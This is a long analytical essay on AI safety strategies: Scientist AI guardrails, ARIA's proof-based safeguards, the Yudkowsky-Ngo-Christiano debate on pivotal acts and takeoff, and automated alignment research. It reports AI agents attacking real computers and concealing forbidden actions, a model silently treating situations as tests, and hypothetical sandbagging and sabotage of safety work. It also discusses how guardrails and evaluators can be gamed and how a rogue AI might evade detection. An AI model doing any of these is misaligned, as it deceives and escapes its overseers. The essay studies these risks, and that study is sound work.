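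One newer method translates a model's internal activity into ordinary text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model together. One copy turns a list of numbers from inside the model into a description, and the other tries to recover the numbers from the description alone. The training rewarded accurate recovery. It did not directly reward readable or true descriptions, but the descriptions became more informative as training went on. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions helped show that the model sometimes treated a situation as a test without saying so.

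According to Lindsey, Anthropic now runs monitors on deployed models that are based on tools that produce such text, though the tools aren't yet reliable enough to be the main line of defence. Such monitors matter more as models get better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning. So people are using the microscope mainly to monitor systems that act, whereas Hubinger planned to learn from systems that don't. Learning new science from a model would also require more from the tools, because a scientist would have to test a newly described law of nature independently, while an auditor can check a description of a model's suspicions against the model's behaviour.

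### An AI that weighs theories and estimates harm

Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern deep learning, and colleagues proposed a question-answering system in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Cohen is among the co-authors. Their *Scientist AI* has a world model, which proposes theories that could explain the available data, and an inference step, which uses those theories to answer questions. The world model gives each theory a weight according to Bayes' rule:

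P(theory | data) ∝ P(theory) × P(data | theory)

A theory gains weight if it was plausible to begin with and makes the data likely. The inference step then averages over the theories:

P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(answer | question, theory) × P(theory | data)

Suppose someone asks whether releasing a chemical would cause serious harm. A theory with 90% of the weight puts the chance at 0.1%, and another with 10% of the weight puts it at 30%. The weighted average is about 3%, roughly 30 times the estimate from the best theory alone.

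The system also treats a sentence in its data as something a person wrote, which may or may not be true. Its theories have to explain why the person wrote it, and the explanation may be that they were lying. Ordinary language models first learn to imitate what people write, and Bengio and colleagues worry that this teaches the models human goals and deceit.

No computer can add up the predictions of every possible theory, so a neural network has to learn to approximate the result. The plan therefore needs strong optimization to find good theories and to train that network. Bengio and colleagues expect that more computing power would bring the answers closer to the correct probabilities, which would make a stronger Scientist AI safer. As with BoMAI, the argument is most convincing in the limit and is less informative about the errors of a particular network with limited training.

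The Scientist AI is intended for ordinary science, for research on how to build superintelligence safely, and as a *guardrail* for AI agents. Before an agent acts, the guardrail estimates the chance that the action will cause a specified harm and blocks the action if the chance is above a threshold.

The right threshold depends on how many actions the agent takes. If the guardrail allows actions with up to a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, and an agent takes a million independent actions at that limit, the chance of at least one disaster is about 63%. An agent that searches for mistakes in the guardrail is a worse problem. Suppose the guardrail wrongly passes one harmful plan in a billion. Finding such a plan takes about 30 bits of optimization, which a capable agent might manage.

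In an earlier paper, *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Bengio, Cohen and others suggested relying on the most pessimistic theory that is still plausible. In the chemical example, the guardrail would use 30% instead of 3%. This makes dangerous mistakes rarer but also blocks more harmless actions, and people in a hurry may switch the guardrail off.

In June 2025, Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit, with about $30 million to develop the Scientist AI. He told the *Guardian* that LawZero would first try to show that the method works using freely available models, then look for companies or governments to pay for larger versions. He also said that a guardrail has to be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. If so, every improvement in agents raises the minimum capability a useful guardrail needs, and a small laboratory can't build an adequate one without much more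 money and computing power.

### Proofs about a model of the world

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds high-risk research, began a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI in 2024. Its first director, David Dalrymple, wanted the evidence for safety to be a mathematical proof. The approach has these parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how some part of the world works, such as an electricity grid
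- a safety specification, which says what must not happen there, such as a blackout in a hospital
- a proof checker, which verifies that a proposed system will meet the specification if the world model is correct.

People write the model and the specification with help from AI. A powerful AI then searches for a way to run the grid and for a proof that it is safe. As with the theorem-proving oracle, a simple program checks the work of an AI that nobody trusts, but here people get to use what the AI has designed. They also monitor the real grid and switch to a simpler backup system if the grid stops behaving as the model predicts.

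The checker allows the search for a controller and a proof to use any amount of optimization, but it doesn't catch errors in the world model. Suppose a proof shows that the chance of a major blackout is below one in a million per year, but there is a 1% chance that the model omits something important. If such an omission would cause a blackout one time in ten, the real risk is about one in a thousand, a thousand times the proven limit. A strong optimizer can make this worse because it may find solutions that look good only because of what the model leaves out.

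That makes the plan more promising for power grids and other engineered systems than for tasks that depend on how people will react. No one has a mathematical model of international politics that could support such a proof. By late 2025 the programme had shifted its emphasis towards general tools for writing models and specifications and checking proofs about them, partly because general-purpose AI was improving quickly at mathematics and programming. The shift is sensible, and it also makes the programme rely on models that other organizations train.

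### Whether skill brings aims with it

All these plans assume that an AI can become highly skilled without acquiring aims that make it dangerous. Drexler supports this with philosopher Nick Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis*, that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. People usually cite the thesis to argue that a very intelligent AI might have terrible goals, but Drexler points out that it equally allows a very intelligent system to have small goals. For example, a service might have to finish a translation in two seconds, and trying to gain power would only get in the way.

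This shows that skilled systems with bounded aims are possible, but developers also need a way to train them. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Hubinger and colleagues argued that training a model to do well at a task may produce a model that searches for ways to reach some aim. That aim may differ from the one the developers intended, and the model's behaviour in training may not reveal the difference. BoMAI's memory problem is an example, since "get a high reward in this episode" has more than one reading that fits everything the AI has experienced.

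Even a system that only predicts could develop an incentive to influence the world. If developers reward it whenever its forecasts come true, it may do better by making forecasts that lead people to fulfil them. Bengio and colleagues therefore want to keep the Scientist AI's training separate from any effects its answers have on the world. This addresses that incentive, but the trained network could still contain planning that nobody intended.

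The type of task probably matters a lot. An AI can predict the shape of a protein without planning months ahead, but a two-year research project requires someone to choose experiments, obtain equipment and recover from setbacks. A takeover would need the same abilities. People can do that planning themselves and give the AI only the pieces. The assumption is therefore most believable for work that people can divide and check, as in the 20-step project, and least believable when an AI has to manage the whole project.

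Recent experience with agents is discouraging. Lindsey reports that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computers and tried to cover up actions that their developers had forbidden. Companies had trained these models to act and to complete long tasks, which the plans in this section are meant to avoid. The incidents show that useful agents can learn to behave badly, but not that a model that only answers questions would do the same.

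### Who acts on the answers

A model that never acts can't stop another company from building an agent, so people have to use its answers to do that. They might, for example, build a new defensive technology from a STEM AI's designs. Drexler hopes that defenders will use AI services to prepare before any superintelligent agent exists, and thinks that a well-prepared world could contain such an agent even if it were misaligned. He assumes that the services will arrive before the agent and that defenders will have time to use them. A guardrail restrains only the agents whose owners install it, so owners need a legal requirement or a strong commercial reason to do so.

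Delay makes these plans harder to carry out. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a given AI workload falls by a factor of at least four each year. At that rate, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years, and far more people could afford it, including some with no interest in a bounded design.

People can also turn a safe question-answering system into part of an agent. If a company repeatedly asks which action is most likely to raise its profits and carries out the answer, the company and the AI together pursue profit much as an agent would. Drexler expects human organizations that use AI services to seek power and resources, and concedes that the services could empower bad actors and make dangerous agents easier to build. Human judgement protects against this only if the people involved understand the plans and are willing to reject some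 of them.

### The pressure to build agents

The writer Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that systems that only give advice will lose to systems that act. Agents don't have to wait for a person to approve each step. They can also become more capable by choosing which data to collect, which experiments to run and how to use their computing time. Hubinger saw the same difficulty for microscope AI, which can't supply a web assistant or an AI chief executive if that is what customers want.

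Drexler replies that speed matters mostly for tactical decisions, such as steering a vehicle or reacting to an attack. Quality matters more in strategic decisions, and an AI that could make an excellent decision could also suggest excellent options for people to choose from. Senior decision-makers will probably want to keep their authority anyway. He adds that self-improving agents offer little extra value to anyone who can already order whatever service they need.

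His reply is fairly convincing for decisions about war or the direction of a company, but a lot of valuable work lies between steering and strategy. Genewein and colleagues mention AI that translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and AI that found nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system and drafted repairs for them. Requiring a person to approve every small step would have removed most of the advantage. Someone who wants to make money may also much prefer an agent that earns it without supervision to a set of services.

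Bengio and ARIA try to work with this pressure. A company with a good guardrail could keep its agents and still have some protection. ARIA hopes that proofs will let companies sell AI to operators, such as those running power grids, who would not accept an unproven system. This gives companies a reason to adopt the safeguards, but only where customers or regulators insist on that level of safety. Elsewhere, an agent without a guardrail will usually be cheaper and faster.

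## 2021 and 2022: The argument that no safely weak AI is enough, and the replies

The plans described so far limit an AI's task, goals or knowledge, and assume that it can still do enough to matter. In 2021 and 2022 Yudkowsky argued that an AI weak enough to be passively safe can't do enough, whatever people use it for. He worked through the argument online with Richard Ngo, a researcher on AI governance. MIRI published their conversations with several other debates as the *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*. He put the argument more bluntly in *AGI Ruin* in June 2022. Paul Christiano and Andrew Critch, another AI researcher, replied the same month.

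### The argument step by step

1. An AI that is safe because it is weak does not stop the next developer from building a dangerous one.
2. Stopping that developer, and everyone who comes later, takes a very large act.
3. People can't perform this act without AI. If they could, they would have no reason to wait for AI.
4. The AI therefore has to work out something that people could not.
5. An AI that can do this could also disempower humanity if it were misaligned, so it is not passively safe.

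It follows that no passively safe AI can perform a pivotal act.

In Yudkowsky's experience, most suggestions for using AI safely fail at the first step. He granted that people might deploy GPT-4 on Twitter to supply scientifically literate arguments, and that this would be "cool", but said it would not stop another company from destroying the world six months later. He told Ngo that even in the best case, AGI would be limited to a very few developers for three months to two years, and that someone would have to act in that time.

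The act has to be large because the other developers don't want to be stopped and are about as capable as whoever tries to stop them. Yudkowsky concluded that the AI would have to be noticeably better than people at something like molecular engineering. If human ability were enough, he said, he would be gathering the smartest people alive to do the job directly.

Failed human attempts give a rough lower bound on the optimization required. If people have made 10,000 serious attempts to find a way of stopping dangerous AI and all have failed, the chance that one more succeeds is probably below one in 3,000. Success would then take more than about 11 bits of optimization, measured against a human attempt, and could take 15 or 50. But the calculation doesn't show how an AI would have to supply those bits. It might need one insight beyond any person, or it might make a very large number of ordinary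 attempts that people can check.

Yudkowsky gave two reasons for the last step, that such an AI would be dangerous. The first is that similar tasks draw on the same abilities. Nobody can train a system to drive red cars very well and leave it unable to drive blue ones, and he thinks the same is true of inventing nanotechnology and taking over the world. The second is that the AI can't practise the task it is needed for. Developers can let an AI fail millions of times at a cheap, safe task, but not a thousand times at shutting down the world's AI projects, because people would notice. The AI would have to carry its skill over from safe tasks to an enormous, unfamiliar one, and an AI that can do that can probably do many other things nobody trained it for.

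Yudkowsky compared a running AI of this kind to a nuclear core, which stays safe only as long as its design keeps it from melting down. He therefore concluded that its builders would have to align it while it was strong enough to kill everyone, not that nobody could survive building one. He set a low standard for success and would accept an AI that did the job with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

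### Burning all GPUs as a gauge of power

Yudkowsky's usual example of a large enough act was to "burn all GPUs", the chips developers use to train and run AI. In the version he gave Ngo, an AI designs self-replicating machines that spread through the open air and melt every GPU in the world.

He was not proposing to burn GPUs. He believed that every act powerful enough to work was politically unacceptable, and he would not name the one he had in mind. The GPU example let him indicate how much power such an act would take while still denying that he planned to burn GPUs. He called the example a "mild overestimate" of the power needed, and pointed out that if it were exact, burning GPUs would be the smallest sufficient act and therefore the right one to choose. Burning GPUs is also needlessly hard to do safely, since the machines would have to find chips throughout a complicated world without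 harming anything else.

He also used the example to test other people's alignment proposals, asking whether each would work on a system that could shut down all the world's GPUs. He said many failed because the system was either too weak to do this or no longer easy to align.

Readers have to rely on Yudkowsky's judgement that the gauge is accurate, because he keeps the real act secret. It might take nearly as much ability as burning all GPUs, or far less. Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, gave a reason to think the gauge overstates the ability needed. He argued that a laboratory powerful enough to destroy everyone's chips could also dictate a new world order, and that governments would be right to see it as a threat to their existence. A restriction that governments support doesn't require an AI that can overpower them, and Christiano thought ordinary political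 influence had a better chance of restricting powerful computers, although success would be unusual by historical standards.

The gauge also ranks tasks in an unexpected order. Ngo's first suggestion for a pivotal act was to have AI make progress on alignment faster than people can. Yudkowsky thought this more dangerous than nanotechnology, because the AI would have to write AI code and understand human psychology in great detail. If he is right, alignment research, the most popular use for limited AI, is one of the worst choices.

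### Ngo on scientific skill and dangerous goals

Ngo doubted that an AI has to become dangerous to become very good at science. In *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty* (2021), he pointed out that systems had mastered chess, Go, the video game StarCraft and protein folding with much less general intelligence than people had expected. He thought this would continue until AI was superhuman at proving theorems, programming and many types of scientific research.

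Yudkowsky accepted part of this. In a comment on Ngo's statement, he said he was "pretty fine" with the idea of an AI proving the Riemann hypothesis before any AI could end the world. If aliens offered an aligned superintelligence in exchange for a computer-checkable proof of another famous conjecture, he said, the best plan might well be to build a narrow system that had learned a vast number of mathematical patterns and searched through them very fast. But he saw no theorem whose proof would save the world in reality.

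In the conversation, the two of them went through tasks that demand progressively more:

- To prove a theorem that people have chosen, an AI needs to know nothing about the physical world, and a program can check the result.
- To explain data from a particle collider that it neither built nor ran, it has to form theories about the real world.
- To design its own experiments, it also has to search for actions that will have particular effects, which is a kind of planning.
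- To invent nanotechnology, it has to do all of this in a field where nobody has yet found the right concepts or even the right questions.

Yudkowsky agreed that the easier tasks are safer, but he knew of no pivotal act that uses only those tasks. AlphaFold, for example, can't invent new scientific concepts or use them.

Ngo then asked whether an AI could write excellent plans without pursuing goals of its own. Yudkowsky answered that the danger comes from the work the plan has to do. He could easily write a harmless program that prints an instruction for Ngo to save the world, but it would be useless because all the difficult thinking would remain. He added that a system that solved only hypothetical problems would be a little safer than one that acted, but someone could give it the real world as a hypothetical problem.

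Nate Soares, who was moderating, compared a good plan to a laser that has to hit a small, distant target and must correct for any fog or mirror in the way. An operator trying to switch the AI off would also deflect the beam, but people want the plan to correct for every obstacle except that one.

The comparison applies better to a plan that has to overcome opponents for years than to a piece of research. A recipe for a stronger alloy doesn't need to account for anyone interfering with it. The AI that finds the recipe may still need to plan its own work, but over a much shorter period and with far fewer obstacles.

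Ngo suggested that training could exploit this difference. An AI that had only ever run experiments lasting hours or days might be brilliant at those but lose track of what it was doing after a week. Yudkowsky liked the tactic but doubted that the limit would hold. He recalled a language model trained on passages of about 380 tokens (words or pieces of words) that could then handle about 4,000. Ngo did not find a tenfold increase surprising. By that measure, an AI that learned on one-day tasks might manage ten-day ones, which is probably still well short of what a takeover would require.

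He also asked whether an AI could spend 99% of its effort on the problem and only 1% on manipulating the people who would carry out its plan. Yudkowsky replied that 1% would be lethal in an AI that designs nanosystems, and that the share would have to be so small that the AI never finished a thought about manipulating them.

They also disagreed about human evolution. People became far more capable than chimpanzees in a short time, and Yudkowsky took this as a hint that general ability can appear suddenly. Ngo thought that chimpanzees already have much of the necessary intelligence but evolved without a culture that rewards using it for technology. He thought AI wouldn't get the same sudden boost, because it learns from human culture from the beginning. In a comment, the researcher Beth Barnes questioned the comparison. She found it plausible that predicting the world and influencing it are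 much more alike than doing science and surviving among chimpanzees are.

Neither man persuaded the other. Ngo said that walking through the steps of inventing nanotechnology made Yudkowsky's view more compelling, but he wasn't sure how much of that came from a vague feeling that intelligence is magic. Yudkowsky conceded that an AI with a large collection of shallow skills might be able to engineer nanosystems without ever learning to think about people. He called this one of the more plausible "miracles" but did not expect it. Both accepted that such an AI is possible in principle. They disagreed about which kind of AI developers would build first, which only experience with real systems can settle.

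### Whether people need a superhuman AI to act

Ngo named two other acts that might be enough. An AI could help monitor every AGI project, so that the United States and China could work on a joint one without either fearing that the other was secretly racing ahead. Or AI could supply evidence of the danger compelling enough to make world leaders slow development.

Yudkowsky rejected both. He thought that monitoring strict enough to work was politically impossible, and that looser monitoring would fail once the knowledge spread. He also thought the AI would contribute little, so if monitoring could work, people could do it already. He believed convincing world leaders would require superhuman manipulation, which he considered about the worst skill to try to align.

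But an AI doesn't have to be a skilled persuader to provide evidence. It may alarm officials by breaking into a supposedly secure network in front of them. Christiano counted convincing demonstrations of risk among the ways that AI could help. In an earlier essay, Critch expected companies to develop surprising abilities before AGI, and thought they could show these to influential outsiders who would then support regulation. People might therefore manage in a few years what they can't manage now, because they will have seen more. The claim that they would already have acted if they could act at all leaves out this possibility.

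Christiano agreed with Yudkowsky that the world might react in a totally unproductive way even if everyone accepted that the risk was real, and said the response to COVID-19 had made him less confident that the world would respond sensibly.

Comments on Ngo's statement suggest how large the act would have to be. Yudkowsky thought it absurd to compare a ban on AI with the ban on chemical weapons, since people hated chemical weapons and nobody was making a fortune from the equipment. He said a ban on AI would need credible threats of military force against countries that had been allies. The researcher Carl Shulman agreed that banning AI would be much harder, but pointed out that the most advanced chips depend on a single supply chain, which includes lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML. Yudkowsky then lowered his estimate of the international cooperation needed, from the level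 seen in the Second World War to perhaps that of the First. Shulman guessed that if ASML disappeared, the world would take between two and ten years to rebuild its capacity.

This exchange weakens the argument that a very large act requires a superhuman AI. Countries fought both world wars without AI. If controlling chips takes an effort on that scale, the obstacle is that governments are unwilling, and they don't need an AI to work out how to do it. It may still be right to expect that they won't. By the end of the debate, Ngo was less optimistic about governance and thought the risk from AI was higher than he had before. A ban would also only buy time, which helps if people have a good way to use it.

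### One act or many

Christiano rejected the search for a single pivotal act, which he thought produced unrealistic stories about the future and bad advice for AI companies. In his view, aligned AI systems can reduce the danger in several ways at once, even if none is decisive. They can advance alignment research, demonstrate the risk, and use up the "free energy" that a misaligned AI might otherwise use to grow explosively. For example, if other systems have already fixed insecure computers and taken the most profitable work, a rogue AI will find fewer machines to seize and less money to earn.

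Critch (2022), in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, agreed with Yudkowsky that there is no weak pivotal act. He therefore proposed giving up on acts by one institution and having many institutions bring about the same result together. His example was an "AI immune system", in which the whole internet becomes much more secure and a network of devices is ready to disable, with an electromagnetic pulse, any equipment that seems to be running a rogue AI. Critch would call this a pivotal act if one company imposed it on the world, but a *pivotal process* if several states and companies designed, built and installed different parts of it.

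Critch argued that the process is safer because it doesn't change the whole world at once, and that it is also easier in some respects. A company that plans to destroy its rivals' computers frightens those rivals into racing to act first. It also has to hire people who are willing to violate property rights and national borders for what they think is the greater good, and its managers may wonder whether those people will turn on them. Critch did not predict that the many institutions would succeed in coordinating.

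Yudkowsky answered in the comments that the immune system sounds less frightening only because it is vague. He asked whether "more secure" meant that superhuman AI had rewritten the world's software so that nobody could hack it, even through flaws in the hardware. He also asked who would control the pulse devices, how they would watch every computer, and what would happen to countries that refused. He said he had talked about burning GPUs in order to be frank about how scary such things are.

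Securing the detector of rogue AI may be the hardest part, and commenters discussed it in another exchange under Critch's essay. One explained that engineers can already make some systems practically impossible to break into by using simple hardware, fixed software and very few connections. Another replied that the detector can't be that simple. It has to take in huge amounts of information, interpret it, and receive updates as AI changes, which gives an attacker more ways in. A rogue AI might disable the detector first, or move to computers that the pulses couldn't reach.

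Dividing the work among a hundred countries makes the devices easier to install, but it doesn't make a reliable detector easier to invent. A process requires less optimization than a single act only if its hardest part is also easier. Critch's proposal has a clearer political advantage, because governments that build the system themselves don't need an AI to force it on them.

Many small improvements may also fail to be enough if attackers have an advantage over defenders of equal strength. Suppose defenders have to protect 1,000 important systems, and each has a 99.9% chance of surviving an attack. All 1,000 survive only about 37% of the time. If one breach is fatal, as it might be if it let a misaligned AI release an engineered disease, then defenders need more than AI as good as the attackers'. But if society can survive and repair ten breaches, it will almost certainly be fine. So the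 case for many small improvements depends heavily on which kinds of attack a rogue AI could use.

### Building large projects from small tasks

In his point about practice, Yudkowsky assumes that one AI has to do something enormous that it has never tried. Christiano instead expected developers to train early powerful systems on smaller tasks with quick feedback, then combine them in large projects. Many people would take part at first, and AI would gradually take over more of the work. No system would have to go straight from safe exercises to inventing nanotechnology alone.

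This answers the claim that the AI must do something people can't. People may be able to do a job, but not soon enough. Suppose a project needs 10,000 person-years of work that a good engineer could do. A thousand engineers would take ten years, and a competitor might finish first. If 10,000 AI systems could do the same work, each five times as fast as a person, they would finish in about ten weeks without needing any idea that an engineer couldn't have. Christiano thought that speed and low cost would let AI transform the world well before it needed to understand much of it better than people do.

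He had first said that AI would also make human contributions to alignment obsolete by that stage. When a commenter questioned this, he withdrew it and said that AI and people would probably still have different strengths to combine.

The engineering example has two problems. First, someone has to divide the project, and it may not be clear how to divide a new science into parts. In a review of Christiano's list, Vanessa Kosoy doubted that people could split up this kind of reasoning. A reader can check each line of a formal proof on its own, but may need to follow a long informal argument from the beginning to understand a later passage. Second, 10,000 fast engineers are not weak, even if each one is no smarter than a person. If they were misaligned and cooperated, they might be able to do a great deal of harm.

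Christiano also argued that people would be able to check what the AI proposed. He wrote that in research and development "verification is much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". If one design in a thousand works and a test takes an hour, an only moderately skilled AI can propose a thousand designs, and testers can find the good one in 1,000 hours. The tests then supply about ten bits of the optimization.

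In much of engineering, checking is easier than inventing. But it can still be too hard, especially in alignment research, where a test that shows how an AI behaves now may not show how it would behave with more power. Christiano himself warned that people who judge an AI's answers make mistakes, and that the AI will eventually learn those mistakes. He also agreed that companies can sell valuable products without solving alignment, so failures in the market won't force them to solve it in time. But he thought experiments could teach researchers a lot before the first attempt on which everything depends, and that Yudkowsky often wrote as though they couldn't.

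Yudkowsky feared that any AI able to do pivotal work would also be able to manipulate the people checking it. Christiano thought either ability might come first, but gave several reasons to expect AI to become good at research before manipulation. He expected developers to train AI mainly on research, give it research tools, and have large numbers of systems work together. He also argued that evolution prepared people much better for dealing with each other than for doing science, so AI might surpass them in science first.

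### How fast the change comes

Small contributions need time to add up, so much of the disagreement depends on *takeoff*, the change from AI roughly as capable as people to AI far beyond them. In 2021, MIRI summarized Christiano's position as a "soft takeoff". He thought developers already had essentially the right technology in systems such as GPT-3, and that its effects would grow gradually and predictably as they used more computing power. Yudkowsky expected a "hard takeoff". He thought nobody yet knew how to build AGI, and that when someone found out, the AGI would come as a surprise and soon be able to save or destroy the world.

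Suppose 200 alignment researchers become ten times as productive with the help of AI. If this lasts two years before AI becomes dangerous, they do 20 years' worth of work at their old pace. If it lasts two months, they do 20 months' worth. So the same AI could be enough or nearly useless, depending on how long this period lasts.

Christiano expected AI that could double the pace of AI research to also greatly speed up alignment research, so he did not think self-improvement would suddenly carry AI past the point where it could help with alignment. He also argued that AI able to invent nanotechnology would not appear without warning. Developers constantly reward impressive work, so training would weed out systems that hid their abilities, and slightly less capable AI would already have done slightly less impressive things. Kosoy replied that an AI might do its best in a field where training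 data was plentiful and deliberately fail in another where it was scarce. Such an AI could look good at product design and bad at alignment research for reasons nobody understood.

Christiano expected a slower takeoff than Yudkowsky did, but still a fast one. He thought the world would more likely take years than decades to go from AI with a large impact to being unrecognizable, and saw a real chance that it would take months. He also agreed that AI had a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity. (By November 2026 he thought the risk of a takeover within three years was high.) He disagreed with Yudkowsky mainly about whether AI could do useful work before that point, and did not claim that people would use the opportunity well.

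### How far the argument reaches

Most of the steps are claims about the world that evidence could change. The table shows where the speed of takeoff matters.

| Claim | What it depends on | What a slow takeoff would change |
|---|---|---|
| A weak AI that does nothing to other developers leaves them free to continue | Little; it is nearly true by definition | Nothing |
| Stopping them takes a very large act | The supply of chips, politics, and whether attackers have the advantage | Smaller actions have time to add up |
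| People can't do it without AI | What governments are willing to do | People see more evidence and have longer to reach agreements |
| The AI has to work out what people can't | Whether people can divide the work and check it | AI of ordinary ability can do more of the work |
| An AI that can do this is dangerous if misaligned | Which abilities training produces together | Developers can study weaker systems first |

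The argument makes a good case for the weak form of the pessimistic answer, that no single task done by a passively safe AI ends the danger. Critch accepts this much. People had also looked for a counterexample for years without finding one, which is evidence but not proof. The strict definition of a pivotal act makes the claim easier to defend but also less informative.

The middle form, that many small contributions aren't enough either, doesn't follow. The fourth step infers what one AI must do from what people can't do, which leaves out large numbers of modest systems whose work people can check. Yudkowsky's fears about a fast takeoff, a single fatal attack and unreliable checking could fill this gap. But they rest on disputed forecasts, and Christiano had plausible answers to several of them.

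The argument offers no support for the strong form, that people as they are now could not solve alignment even with much more time. The argument is about what an AI must be able to do before a competitor catches up, and a long, effective halt would remove that deadline. Yudkowsky's later advice that humanity should "back off and augment" its intelligence rests on a different claim, that people can't learn enough from weak, safe systems to get a dangerous one right the first time.

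## From 2022: AI as an alignment researcher

In 2022 Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI, proposed using AI to do alignment research, a task Yudkowsky had called more dangerous than nanotechnology. Leike thought people might never solve the whole alignment problem by themselves, and that they didn't have to. They could aim for a "minimal viable product", a business term for the simplest usable version of a product. Here that meant an AI aligned well enough to speed up research on aligning more capable AI. Researchers call this use of AI *automated alignment research*.

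The AI would not need to be smarter than the best human researchers, because it could work faster and try more ideas at once. It would not need access to the open internet either. People would pick out its good ideas. Leike told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that "evaluation is easier than generation" for many tasks, including alignment research. Christiano had argued the same about research in general. If they are right, choosing the best of a million ideas provides about 20 bits of optimization.

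### The Superalignment team

OpenAI adopted a version of the plan in July 2023. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and set it the goal of building "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher". The company would then use vast amounts of computing power to scale up the work and align superintelligence step by step. It gave itself four years and promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured so far. The method had three parts:

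1. Train the AI on tasks that people can't grade well. Other AI systems would help with the grading, which researchers call *scalable oversight*. The team would also study how training on tasks that people can grade carries over to tasks that they can't.
2. Check the trained AI by automatically searching for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble inside the network.
3. Test the whole procedure by deliberately training misaligned models and seeing whether the checks catch them.

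OpenAI disbanded the team, which had about 25 remaining members, in May 2024, days after Sutskever and Leike left. Half a dozen people who knew the team's work told the journalist Kahn (2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power…*) that it never got anything close to the promised share, and that managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips. One said nobody had settled whether the promise meant 20% every year, 5% every year, or very little until the fourth year. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. Leike wrote on leaving that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and later worked on alignment at Anthropic.

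The team published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but it never had the resources to try the full plan. Its end is therefore weak evidence about whether the plan is technically sound, and better evidence about whether a company will pay for it.

### A chain of successors

The first automated researcher only has to help people align an AI slightly more capable than itself, rather than a superintelligence. That AI then helps align the next one. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, by Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, describes a version of this plan. People and copies of the first researcher, Agent 0, study its successor, Agent 1, and estimate the chance that it is *scheming*, or covertly pursuing a hidden objective. If the chance is low enough, developers use Agent 1 to help align Agent 2.

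This requires several things to be true:

- Developers can make the first automated researcher trustworthy without AI at that level to help them.
- Research ability at the level of the best people, running in many copies, is enough to align something a little stronger.
- Someone can tell whether each attempt has succeeded.
- The research gets done before any developer's AI crosses the danger threshold.

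*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a reply to a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, describes a scenario in which 10,000 copies of an excellent researcher run at ten times human speed. In three months they would do 25,000 person-years of work. But each copy would have only two and a half years to think, so if each discovery depends on the one before, progress would be slower than the total implies.

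People who check the work also slow it down. If AI does a fraction *p* of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old pace, then

speed-up = 1/(1 − *p*)

*Could We Automate AI Alignment Research?* applies this formula to a paper that takes 100 hours to write and one hour to evaluate. If AI does the writing, research goes about 100 times as fast, so each week produces roughly two years' work. Leike had spoken of "thousands of years of equivalent work within every week". Even one thousand years a week would require AI to do 99.998% of the work, so people would have to leave nearly all the checking to AI too.

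Mistakes can also build up along the chain. If each handover goes well 99% of the time, ten in a row go well about 90% of the time. At 95% each, that falls to about 60%. These figures assume that no later AI repairs an earlier mistake, but *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* argues that later AIs would. An AI that reliably follows instructions on research tasks lasting 12 months could build one that does so on 24-month tasks. Many copies of the first AI could grade the second together, or test it on old forecasting questions whose answers only the graders have seen. Alignment would then improve from one AI to the next. But an AI can repair only the flaws that it or someone else can detect, so the plan depends heavily on evaluation.

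### Choosing whatever convinces

Suppose an AI proposes ways to align its successor. One proposal in 1,000 is right, and right proposals always convince the people judging them. One in 100 is wrong but equally convincing. Among 1,000 proposals, the judges will on average be convinced by one that is right and ten that are wrong. If they choose any proposal that convinces them, they have about a 9% chance of choosing a right one.

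As with BoMAI, searching longer doesn't change the share of convincing proposals that are right. Finding a convincing proposal takes about 6.5 bits of optimization, and finding a right one takes about ten. The other 3.5 bits have to come from better evaluation. A stronger AI that searches for convincing proposals won't provide them, and may make things worse if it learns to be more persuasive.

The table shows the effect of some changes, assuming that reviewers never reject a right proposal.

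| Change | Share of accepted proposals that are right |
|---|---|
| None | 9% |
| The AI makes ten times as many convincing wrong proposals | 1% |
| A reviewer catches 90% of the convincing wrong ones | 50% |
| A second reviewer independently catches 90% of the rest | 91% |
| The second reviewer misses the same errors as the first | 50% |

So the selection method limits how good Leike's best of a million ideas can be. Modest improvements in evaluation help a lot, provided reviewers don't share blind spots.

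### Carlsmith's three objections and his replies

Carlsmith thinks automated alignment research is the most important way to use AI for safety. He takes three objections to such uses most seriously:

- **Evaluation failures.** People can't judge the AI's work well enough to get good work out of it.
- **Differential sabotage.** An AI that wants power deliberately does worse work on safety than on other tasks.
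- **Dangerous rogue options.** An AI that is able to help much is also able to disempower humanity, so people would have to align it first.

In reply to the first, Carlsmith sorts research by how people judge it. Some work improves a number, such as how often a model cheats on a test. Other work resembles ordinary science, in which researchers interpret experiments and test predictions. With *conceptual research*, such as philosophy or the overall argument that a new AI is safe, people can do little except think and argue. People have a good record of judging science but a weak one with conceptual work.

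Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that building the first automated researcher will mostly take experimental work. A large supply of AI labour could then improve the methods for judging conceptual work, for example by running many tests of scalable oversight. Companies also want AI that can do research in biology and physics, so they have commercial reasons to solve some of the same evaluation problems. He warns that they may solve them too late, when AI is rapidly speeding up its own development.

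Yudkowsky and Wentworth are less hopeful. They expect that if people who don't know how to align AI train an AI to do it, the AI will return those people's mistakes in a more polished form. Joshua Clymer proposes a way around this in *Training AI to do alignment research we don’t already know how to do*. Graders would reward an AI for how it handles evidence and uncertainty, using questions on which they have no strong opinions, such as how student loan policy affects university enrolment. Developers could then withhold all research from after 2020 and see whether the AI rediscovers the main results.

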